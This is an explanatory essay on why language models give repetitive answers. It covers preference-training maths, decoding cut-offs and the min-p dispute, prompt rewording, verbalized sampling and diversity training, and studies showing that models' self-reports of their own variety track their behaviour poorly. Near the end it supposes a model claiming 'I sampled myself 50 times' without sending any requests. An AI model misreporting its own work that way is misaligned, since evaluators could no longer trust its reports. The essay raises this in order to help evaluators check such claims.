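Before an assistant receives a message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that these templates make assistants' answers much less varied in meaning and topic than simpler prompts do. The paper measured variety with automated metrics, so this result is only indirect evidence about the variety of ideas.

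The finding complicates comparisons with base models, which people usually prompt without a template. In the example at the start, the assistant wrote about rivers 30 percentage points more often than its base model. If the assistant's share fell from 80% to 65% without the template, half of that gap would depend on the template. An evaluator who can run both models should test each with and without it.

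### Why preference training sharpens

In the standard method, developers first train a reward function *r* to give higher scores to the answers that people prefer. They then train the model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its old probabilities:

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

Here π₀(*y*) is the old probability of answer *y* and π(*y*) the new one. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

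At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. This requires *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward function.

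Suppose a model compares time to a river with probability 0.6 and to a thief with probability 0.4, and the river answer's reward is higher by 0.5.

| β | The river's odds are multiplied by | River | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

A reward gap of 0.5 is a mild preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, which developers commonly use to turn comparisons into rewards, it means that people choose the river over the thief 62% of the time. With a weak penalty, the language model chooses the river 99.6% of the time.

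*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that no answer with a positive old probability falls to exactly zero, and presents this as protection against mode collapse. That protection does little for a user if the thief appears only once in about 220 answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this. Without a penalty, the model in this example would maximise its average reward by writing "river" every time. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the answer's probability, which should make probabilities proportional to rewards. With rewards of 1.5 and 1, the river and the thief would then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

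If two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Preference training therefore narrows a choice between equally good metaphors only if something makes their rewards differ. Zhang, Yu and colleagues think the cause is typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of an answer's old probability, the optimum for equally good answers becomes

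π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β).

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, as at a temperature of 0.5, and the river's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.69.

To test for the bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct and checked whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful. It tended to be, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Familiar text may also be clearer, though, so part of this preference could be for real quality.

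The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The fit appears to use the average log-probability per token, while the formula requires the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 50-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.011 for the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.11 instead of 6.7, and the river's probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.61 instead of 0.94. Typicality bias may well decide between equally good answers, but these numbers don't show that it explains most of the collapse.

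The formula also describes the point training is heading toward, but real training stops before reaching it. It doesn't apply to Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, because that stage had no KL penalty.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Decoding settings are easier to change than training. Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied how much valid variety a higher temperature or a different cut-off can recover in 14 models, and found two obstacles.

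One factor is how the model ranks possible next tokens. In a story-writing test, a Qwen model finished the story after each possible next token, and a judge model decided whether the result was valid. Valid tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed with invalid ones. Any method that keeps only the top of the list, such as top-p, must therefore drop valid tokens or admit invalid ones, and the losses multiply with each further token.

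The other obstacle is the shape of the distribution. Suppose a model has to choose a random digit, and each token's probability is a constant fraction of the probability of the token ranked above it. If the ten digits rank first to tenth, that fraction must be 0.63 or lower for them to hold at least 99% of the probability. At 0.63, the most likely digit gets 37%, and the effective number of digits is 5.6 instead of 10. For three-digit sequences, the effective number is about 178 out of 1,000. A higher temperature would make the digits more equally likely, but the model would also produce more tokens that aren't digits.

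To see what better filtering could achieve, the researchers built a filter that kept only tokens the judge had labelled valid, and applied it only to the first two tokens of each answer. They compared it with the ordinary methods, using the best settings that kept at least 80% of answers valid.

| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) |
|---|---|---|
| Only valid tokens, first two steps | 0.40 | 0.69 |
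| Top-k (a fixed number of tokens) | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The diversity scores have uncertainties of 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of the methods may not hold. The result still suggests that the models could give different valid answers that the usual cut-offs missed. The filter changed both embedding distance and wording, but the researchers didn't count ideas. The filter is a diagnostic tool that takes too much computation for ordinary use, since it requires finishing and judging an answer for every candidate token.

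### The dispute over min-p

Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.06 when the top token has a probability of 0.6, and 0.005 when it has a probability of 0.05. Min-p therefore keeps fewer tokens when one has a high probability than when the probability is spread over many. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), by Nguyen and colleagues, introduced the method and claimed that it improved quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures.

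Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the original data and disagreed. The first version of the min-p paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for plain sampling without a cut-off. The paper had also pooled all its conditions in one test, including some in which top-p was set to 0.1, which removes nearly all choice. When the critics compared min-p with each of the two other methods separately, at three temperatures, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons. After they corrected for running twelve tests, only one comparison remained significant, for quality at a temperature of 3.

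They also tested the methods on school maths problems, trying the same number of settings for each. Min-p mostly matched the others or did worse. Nguyen and colleagues responded to the criticism with a second human study, but min-p beat the other methods only under conditions where its own scores were lower than elsewhere, so someone who wanted the best results would have avoided those conditions.

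The critics conclude that min-p doesn't improve quality or diversity. But all twelve differences in their table favour min-p, and chance alone would make about one test in twenty significant. The twelve tests aren't independent, because they share the same raters, but a small advantage remains possible. The original claim that min-p did better "across all settings" is wrong. The raters scored diversity in general, so even a real advantage wouldn't show whether the ideas or only the wording had changed.

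This dispute matters for the Artificial Hivemind study, where the failure of min-p sampling led Jiang and colleagues to call for changes to training. With min-p, 81% of pairs of answers from one model still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampler is weak evidence about other methods, particularly if that sampler never increased diversity. They add that the study hadn't shown any change to training that worked. Schaeffer and Kazdan worked on both critiques, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

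### Rewording the prompt

To test another remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote five variations on "Write a metaphor about time" before they saw any results. One only added the word "creative", another asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and a third asked the model to draw inspiration from an unexpected domain. A fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the last asked it to consider what most language models would write, then do something different. They tried each on the same twelve topics and fifteen models as before.

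All five rewordings raised the embedding measures on average. The table compares the original prompt with the strongest rewordings.

| Measure | Original prompt | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34–35% |
| Unclassifiable answers | 20% | 39–45% |
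| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97–3.99 |

Longer answers can't explain the gains in effective rank, because the poet prompt, which had the largest gain, produced the shortest answers. But the effective number of ideas didn't increase significantly. The smallest *p*-value was 0.39, which a sign test gives when a number rises on eight topics and falls on four.

This is weak evidence that there were no new ideas. The labeller discarded rare ideas, so if a rewording had replaced one common metaphor with twenty rare ones, all twenty would have counted as unclassifiable. The share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, which could mean many new metaphors or just vaguer ones. The rewordings clearly changed the metric and made the favourite idea less dominant, but we won't know whether they widened the range of ideas until someone relabels the answers and keeps the rare ones. Schaeffer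 and colleagues didn't measure quality either.

In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) tried 35 prompts that asked GPT-4 for products students could buy for up to $50. Each conversation produced a list of 100 ideas. The mean cosine similarity between ideas, which is higher when they are more alike, was 0.377 with a plain prompt, 0.368 when the prompt told the model to think like Steve Jobs, and 0.387 when it included an article on brainstorming.

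The best prompt split the work into steps. GPT-4 first listed 100 short ideas, then made them bolder and more different from one another, then wrote the descriptions. This lowered the similarity to about 0.255, close to the 0.243 for ideas from different students. It also raised the estimated number of distinct ideas the method could produce from about 3,700 to 4,700. That estimate counts two ideas as the same when their cosine similarity is 0.8 or more, so it depends on the same embeddings and isn't separate evidence that the ideas were more varied.

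The gain may not carry over to other models. In their later study, Terwiesch and colleagues found that a similar prompt improved considerably on the original GPT-4 but only modestly on GPT-4o. People working without AI still had the most diverse ideas. The next best method was to have a person choose the problem and the model propose the solution.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

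Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each. Typically, the user asks for five responses drawn at random from the full distribution, or only for responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical joke when asked for one joke, but gives something like the range of jokes it learned before post-training when asked for a distribution.

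In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of a direct request. With Tulu 3, it kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 24% for direct requests. These results suggest that training isn't the only way to increase diversity.

People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). They compared stories by plot, poems by style, and jokes by set-up and punchline.

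| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

This is better evidence of new ideas in stories and jokes than any embedding score, and it is evidence of new styles in poems. Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to account for most of the improvement.

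Liu and colleagues found less benefit on simple questions with many correct answers. They measured what share of the correct answers appeared among a model's first 100 answers.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, in the user's prompt | 92% | 93% |
| All answers with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 94% | 87% |
| All answers, in the system prompt | 83% | 76% |
| All answers with probabilities, in the system prompt | 89% | 78% |

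The last row is the original verbalized sampling prompt, and a plain request for all the answers did better with both models. For GPT-4o, the placement of the instruction mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities. Listing facts is a different task from writing stories, so each study's findings could hold for its own task.

A list also gives one user more variety, but the next user may see the same items. In the creative tests, Zhang, Yu and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt as six lists of five, then averaged the distance between all pairs of answers. If all six lists had contained the same five jokes, 83% of the pairs would still have consisted of different jokes, and the score would have been high. Counting the distinct ideas across all the lists would reveal this repetition.

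The paper describes the quality of the basic method's poems as comparable to that of the alternatives, but also reports that both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, especially with smaller models. Larger models avoided the drop when asked to reason first. The extra variety apparently made the answers more useful as training data. Small models trained on maths questions written by other models averaged 36.1% on three maths tests when the questions came from verbalized sampling, 34.3% with plain lists and 30.6% with direct requests.

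### Training a model to vary its answers

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a training method that gives a model six numbered roles. The system prompt contains only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, and the model answers each request once in every role. Each answer is rewarded for quality and, if its quality passes a threshold, also for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five answers. The researchers set the threshold separately for each prompt, using the original model's answers. Without a role, the model is meant to behave normally, so users can ask for variety only when they want it. *PRISM* (2026) also aims for variety on demand, and reports that its method preserved variety while models trained on maths and programming.

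These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning turned off:

| Prompts | Mean distance before | After | Quality before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Hivemind collection | 0.132 | 0.482 | — | — |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Research hypotheses | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for scientific papers | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

The gains are large on three of the four sets and small on the last. The first row has no quality scores because the paper uses accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests instead. That accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but the model took those tests without a role, so it doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers.

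The training rewarded embedding distance, so a rise in it was expected and is weak evidence that the ideas became more varied. With written reasoning turned on, the mean distance on the Hivemind prompts reached 0.909. This corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.09, which is normally expected between texts on unrelated subjects. Quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in that setting, so some of the extra distance may come from answers that drifted away from the question.

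The researchers changed one thing at a time to find out which parts of the method mattered. The full method's embedding diversity was 77% higher than that of the untrained model with numbered roles, so the roles alone were not enough. Rewarding only quality brought diversity below the level of the untrained model with roles. Rewarding only diversity gave the highest diversity scores, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used its roles.

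The best evidence of new ideas is the count that gave the paper its title. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the trained one gave 40. Another example shows that such a count can overstate a model's variety. When the researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model, answering in six roles, named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These look more like variations on the word "night" than a survey of admired literature, and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly, seems an odd choice for a list of the best books.

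## Why a model's own account of its variety is unreliable

Measuring a model's variety takes fifty or more requests and a way of sorting the answers. Asking the model "How varied are your answers to this prompt?" takes one request, and the reply will usually sound sensible. The case against relying on that reply has four steps:

1. Variety is a property of many samples, and an instance normally has access to only one.
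2. The model computes probabilities for the next token, while the probability of an idea is a sum over all the answers that express it.
3. What a model writes about itself may come from text about AI systems in general.
4. The report is itself a sample from the same model, so further copies that give the same report add little.

Each step has exceptions, so the argument makes such reports doubtful without showing that they must be wrong.

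### One instance, one answer

Suppose an instance has written "Time is a river", and the user then asks how varied its metaphors about time are. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) states that "a distribution is a property of many draws", but the instance has only the prompt, one metaphor and the question to work from. It is no better placed to answer than a user who asked for a metaphor only once.

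Unlike a person, an instance of a model normally can't remember earlier answers when asked how much they vary. Even if an app carries over earlier chats, they come from one user and cover many subjects, so they are a poor substitute for repeated answers to the same prompt.

A model could also have learned about its own habits from its training. But most of its training text predates the finished model, so that text can't describe how often the model writes about rivers. The usual rewards in post-training don't provide this information either, because they score each response individually. A model that always writes the same good metaphor gets a high score every time, and the scores don't reflect the repetition.

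This step alone doesn't settle the question, because a language model computes probabilities as it writes and so might, in principle, be able to report how its answers are distributed without ever observing them.

### The probability of an idea is a sum

The probabilities that a model computes are for tokens, and the user is asking about ideas. Arabi and colleagues give the formula that connects the two. If answer *y* has probability P(*y*) and expresses the idea φ(*y*), then

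P(idea) = Σ P(*y*), over all answers *y* with φ(*y*) = idea.

In this invented example, a metaphor about time can open in three ways.

| Opening | Probability of the opening | Chance of a river after it | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is" | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| "Like" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| "The years" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The river's probability is the sum of the last column, 0.79. When an instance's answer opens with "The years", only the third row applies. Once the decoder has picked that opening, the model computes probabilities only for text that continues it, so the 0.80 and 0.90 don't affect the answer. Even the 0.50 is the combined probability of many continuations, and in some of them the river doesn't appear until the last word.

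Even in very short answers, the probability of a token can differ from the probability of the idea it begins. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* gives the example of the actions "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token, so that token's probability can't show which action the model will output.

*Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes each request as producing a chain of reasoning and then an answer, with the probability of each answer depending on the chain. How often an answer appears over many requests is therefore an average over all the chains the model might write. Suppose 60% of the chains lead to the river with probability 0.99, and the other 40% lead to the thief with probability 0.99. The river then appears in about 60% of answers, but after any one chain the model gives a single image a probability of 0.99, which suggests almost no variety.

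### Text about AI systems in general

A model that has no record of its own answers can still describe them fluently, because it has learned from a lot of writing about chatbots. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such descriptions are specific to the model giving them. They used nine evaluations of behaviour, each with many conditions. One measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, with each exam subject as a separate condition. They then asked the model to predict the rate for each condition, both for itself and for "capable AI agents in general".

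The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the model's measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Asking about "you" brought no advantage. The models evidently knew something about how AI assistants behave, and seeing the test items helped them apply it, but other models' answers about themselves worked at least as well as a model's own. Among the twelve configurations, the self-reports of the large models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than those of smaller models.

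The result isn't equally informative for all nine evaluations. On the test of general knowledge, the models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so there was almost nothing model-specific to report. On some tests of how models act as agents, that share was close to 97%, and self-reports did poorly there too. None of the nine evaluations measured the variety of answers, so the study supports this step by analogy, and a model's self-reports might conceivably be more accurate about its metaphors than about its conduct.

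The one consistent effect of naming the model was on harmful behaviours, where reports about "you" were 15 percentage points lower than reports about an AI agent in general. If developers have trained models to treat repetitiveness as a fault, the same bias could lead models to understate their own, but this is a guess.

General knowledge of how people do things can also mislead a model about its own behavior. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how often its solution to a small programming task would use at least one of a list of built-in functions. It estimated 0.92, because one of them, "max", was the idiomatic choice. Only one of five sampled programs used any. If the true rate were 0.92, a result that low would occur about once in 5,000 tries, so the small sample is unlikely to explain the gap. Zeng and colleagues chose this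 case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. The model's reasoning seems to describe accurately what programmers usually write, which would explain why it was wrong about its own programs.

### Fifty copies that agree

If fifty fresh instances of a model give the same report about its variety, their agreement shows that the model's output distribution for that question is narrow, not that the report is true. All fifty reports are samples from that distribution, so they can share the same error. In the formula for effective votes, fifty copies whose errors have a correlation of 1 count as a single vote.

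Blandfort and Pawar's data contain a real case of this. When they split the models' predictions into halves, the halves agreed, so the weak results didn't come from noise in the replies. The predictions were largely consistent but hardly tracked what the models did.

Copies of a model can also agree on a number because the model tends to produce that number. In Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of requests. If fifty copies all give the same percentage for how varied their answers are, they may be agreeing for the same reason, and the percentage may have little to do with their actual variety.

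A report that stays the same whatever the facts carries no information at all. Suppose a model describes its answers as "fairly varied" for every prompt. The odds that a prompt has narrow rather than varied answers, after hearing the report, are

prior odds × P(report | narrow) / P(report | varied) = prior odds × 1/1,

so the evaluator is exactly where they started. In the test of giving up correct answers, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every exam subject. The correlation with its behaviour isn't even defined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the predictions, which is zero. Blandfort and Pawar count such cases as a correlation of zero.

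A model's report of its own variety should change between prompts, because the variety does. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled, the most common idea made up 68% of the answers about time and 24% of those about hope. If fifty copies of the model all predicted about 70% for time and about 25% for hope, their agreement would be harmless and their reports would be worth taking seriously.

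### When one word decides the idea

The sum over answers sometimes has only one term. If a model must reply with only one digit, the digit's probability is the probability of the first token, which the model computes as it answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* includes such a test, with reasoning turned off and a request for a random digit from 0 to 9. The Think version of Olmo 3 gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%. Arabi and colleagues also computed a small Qwen model's exact probabilities for 27 tasks with at most twelve possible outcomes.

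Metaphors can come close to this. After "Time is a", the next word may determine the image, and in that case the model already contains the probabilities for "river" and "thief". A network might also learn to estimate the whole sum without adding up its terms, since the formula doesn't rule that out.

A model may have the numbers somewhere inside it and still report them wrongly. The question about variety comes at a different point in the conversation, so the model's answer has to match what it would compute elsewhere. The decoder also applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the share of rivers that users get can differ from the internal probability. Still, *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted some features of their own output better than other models did. The argument is therefore a reason to call such reports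 unreliable, but it doesn't rule out accurate ones.

### SelfReflect

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran the most direct test in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (2025). They tested whether a model can summarise the answers it might give to a question, and built a score called SelfReflect to grade the summaries. For a question about the main city of France, a good summary might be "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille or Toulouse", if the model names those cities when it answers repeatedly.

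The score rests on a guessing game:

1. The model under test answers the question 50 times.
2. It then gives 50 more answers, and the researchers blank out one word at a time, skipping common words such as "the".
3. A judge model, Qwen2.5 7B, assigns probabilities to the possible missing words twice. Once it has the summary to go on, and once it has the first 50 answers.
4. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, multiplied here by 1,000.

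If the summary contains the same information as the 50 answers, the judge should predict the same words with the same probabilities, and the distance will be small, so lower scores are better. If the summary mentions only Paris when a quarter of the answers name other cities, the judge will assign "Paris" too high a probability, and the distance will be larger.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested the score on summaries whose quality they had controlled. A good summary scored better than one with altered facts in 99.8% of cases, and better than one that only left out some options and details in 94.2%. When a language model rated the summaries directly, it rated the good one higher in only 47.9% of cases on the second, harder comparison, about the same as guessing. The score's rankings also agreed with those of human raters (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) almost as well as the raters agreed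 with one another (0.72).

SelfReflect is better at detecting a missing idea than at detecting a wrong estimate of how often the model gives its most common answer. When one summary indicated which answer was most likely and the other only joined the options with "or", the first scored better in 74% of cases.

The researchers then tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of three collections of factual questions. They compared each model's plain answer, produced by always taking the most probable token, with three kinds of summary.

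| Model | Plain answer | Summary of its possible answers | Summary after step-by-step reasoning | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 101 |

Qwen2.5 72B gave a worse account of its possible answers when asked to describe them than when it simply answered, and reasoning made the account worse still. In all 16 models, asking for a description, with or without reasoning, improved on the plain answer by no more than 2 points. Giving a model ten of its own samples to summarise improved the score by 3 to 7 points in 14 of the 16 models.

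The scores have no natural unit, and even good summaries stay far from zero, so these differences may matter even though they look small on a scale of about 100. Summaries that people wrote after reading samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, and the model's own summaries of samples scored 88 on the same data. It is also hard to score better than the plain answer, because the model gave the same answer every time on half the questions, and for those a single answer is the ideal summary.

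Qwen2.5 72B both understated and overstated the variety of its answers. On 46% of questions, its samples contained several answers, but its plain answer gave only one. On another 36%, the samples agreed on one answer, but the summary written after reasoning listed several. If the samples agreed on only 54% of questions, the reasoning summaries added options the model didn't give on about two thirds of those. The model was apparently listing answers that might be right rather than answers it would produce.

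The extra options in such a list will mislead an evaluator who wants to know how repetitive the model is, but they may help a user who wants the correct answer. In one collection, the summaries written after reasoning contained the correct answer on 74.1% of questions, compared with 71.3% for plain answers and 76.0% for summaries of samples.

Models trained to reason did no better. Qwen3 32B scored 93 with a plain answer, 96 when it reasoned and then summarised its possible answers, and 86 when it summarised ten samples. Qwen3 and Llama 4, both from 2025, are the newest families in the study, and no one seems to have published a repeat on current models. A repeat would be well worth running, on open-ended prompts as well as factual ones. A model that lists too many capitals for France might also list more metaphors for time than it uses, or it might fail to report how often it compares time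 to a river.

### Stated and sampled distributions

Some studies report that models state distributions very accurately, which seems to contradict all this. The question is what the stated distribution describes.

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target distribution, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. In 200 separate requests for one answer, it chose A every time. When asked in a single request to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The error for the 200 answers was 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52 for eight ways of asking for single answers, and 0.03 for both ways of asking for a description.

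The description matches the target but not the model's actual answers. If GPT-4o had given 70% and 30% as a forecast of its own answers, it would have been wrong by 30 percentage points. Repeating a target already in the prompt is also easy, and is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Newer models show a similar gap. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* describes a test in which a model chose which of four servers a security patrol would inspect. Over 1,024 separate requests, it had to pick each server with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each picked one server so rarely that an attacker who had watched their choices could strike it with a 99.9% chance of success, compared with 75% if the choices had been equally likely. The models could identify equal probability as the right policy, so anyone who relied on their description would have expected them to choose evenly.

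Surveys are a harder test, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from American opinion polls. GPT-4o's description of how the public would answer had an average error of 0.22, while the pooled answers of 100 simulated people had an error of 0.46. The two errors were almost uncorrelated across the questions (0.008), so an accurate description of public opinion on a question did not predict accurate simulated answers. Jang and colleagues also compared the descriptions from two open Qwen models with each model's own pooled answers. The distances were 0.51 and 0.56, which means more than half of the probability would have to move for the two to match.

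*CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on tests of cognition, gives the same lesson as a reason to ask models how people's answers would be distributed. At a temperature of 1, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 varied 72% as much as people's, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. Asking models how people would respond makes sense for predicting people, but it would hide these differences in a study meant to describe the models.

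A model can apparently also produce roughly the right variety of answers without being able to describe it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models often described human behaviour more accurately than they simulated it, but models trained on behavioural data tended to do the reverse. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second for its simulated answers and last for its stated distributions.

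A model can describe a distribution inaccurately even when the prompt specifies it. The small Qwen model that Arabi and colleagues tested named the right type of distribution and its parameters for 90 to 100% of targets in five of six families. But for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. When it wrote a list of outcomes with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling, the lists had a median error of 0.71. GPT-4o's near-perfect descriptions were for targets with at most five options, so that accuracy may not hold for small models or longer lists.

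Developers could train a model to sample what it states, so that its answers match its account. Arabi and colleagues rewarded each answer according to how far its frequency in a group of 64 fell short of the target. This removed 79% of the excess error on most of the training targets and 36% on types of distribution that the model hadn't met in training. The method needs a finite list of outcomes and a known target, so it can't yet make a model's metaphors match its claims about them.

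### What numeric ratings measure

A model's rating of itself from 0 to 9 looks more like a measurement than a description in words does. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what such ratings track, using four states: happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

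The internal comparison used probes, which are directions in the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The happiness direction is the difference between the model's average activity when it answered neutral questions under instructions to be happy and under instructions to be sad, adjusted for its spread. The probes passed two checks. Shifting a model's activity along a direction usually changed its writing in the expected way, and instructing the model to be happier raised its score on the happiness probe.

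The researchers read each probe during the model's ordinary response and again just after asking for a rating. Where ratings and probe scores were clearly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings before the question and 13.6% after it. Asking for a rating moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the last response moved it just as far. The ratings were therefore more closely related to the model's state after the question than to the earlier state they were supposed to describe.

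Pushing a model along the direction for the rated state changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But the rating was more closely related to that state's probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32, so the ratings were rarely specific to one state. Larger models didn't give more specific ratings or better track the state before the question, though none of the eight models was close in size to today's leading systems.

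A rating of variety has the further problem that there may be no internal quantity for it to track. Variety is a property of answers that the instance hasn't written, unlike happiness, which, if the probe captures anything like it, is a condition of the model at one moment. The rating question also creates a new context with its own output distribution, so the model gives its "7 out of 10" while processing a question about itself, not while writing a metaphor.

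### A model that samples itself

In the SelfReflect study, models gave better accounts once they had ten of their own answers to read. Those answers came from separate runs, and the instance that summarised them read them as text, as an outsider would. People who read such samples wrote summaries of about the same quality. The useful information was in the samples, so the improvement doesn't require introspection. A model that samples its own answers and counts them is measuring its behaviour from outside.

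The measurement takes fairly little time. Drawing ten answers and summarising them took an average of 3.65 seconds per question, compared with 2.48 for reasoning and then summarising without samples. An assistant that can send requests to its own API could do the same for a prompt about time and report, for example, that 41 of 50 answers used a river. That count would be as trustworthy as an evaluator's, with the same sampling error and disputes over whether "tide" belongs with "river".

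The fifty answers have to come from fresh conversations with the settings users get, not from one long list. An evaluator should also ask for the saved answers and the request log, since a model can write "I sampled myself 50 times" without sending any requests.

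## Testing a model's self-report against its behaviour

A model's claim that its answers are varied is a prediction that an evaluator can check by sampling the model repeatedly. But a correct prediction doesn't show self-knowledge, because anyone familiar with chatbots could guess, for example, that they often compare time to a river. The evaluator therefore has to compare the accuracy of the model's prediction with that of predictions from other sources.

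### A test protocol

Blandfort and Pawar built most of the necessary controls for their tests of other behaviours. A version for variety could have four steps:

1. Collect fifty answers to each of about 100 open-ended prompts, each in a fresh conversation, and calculate the modal share for every prompt.
2. In new conversations, show the model each prompt and ask how many of 100 separate answers to it would share the most common idea. Ask ten times per prompt and average the replies. Turn off any tools, so that the model can't sample itself.
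3. Score the predictions against the measured shares.
4. Score a constant guess, other models' predictions about this model, and the estimates of a reader who sees only some of its answers.

The prompts need to differ in how varied the model's answers to them are. When Jang and colleagues had a model play survey respondents, 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question produced the same answer in all fifty runs. On prompts like these, a model that always predicted almost no variety would usually be right, even if it couldn't tell which prompts produce more varied answers.

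The test should also include some prompts on which the model's habits differ from those of other models, because general knowledge about chatbots wouldn't help anyone predict those answers. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares one-word answers from 105 models, Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" in all eight runs, although gouda wasn't the most common answer among the models as a group.

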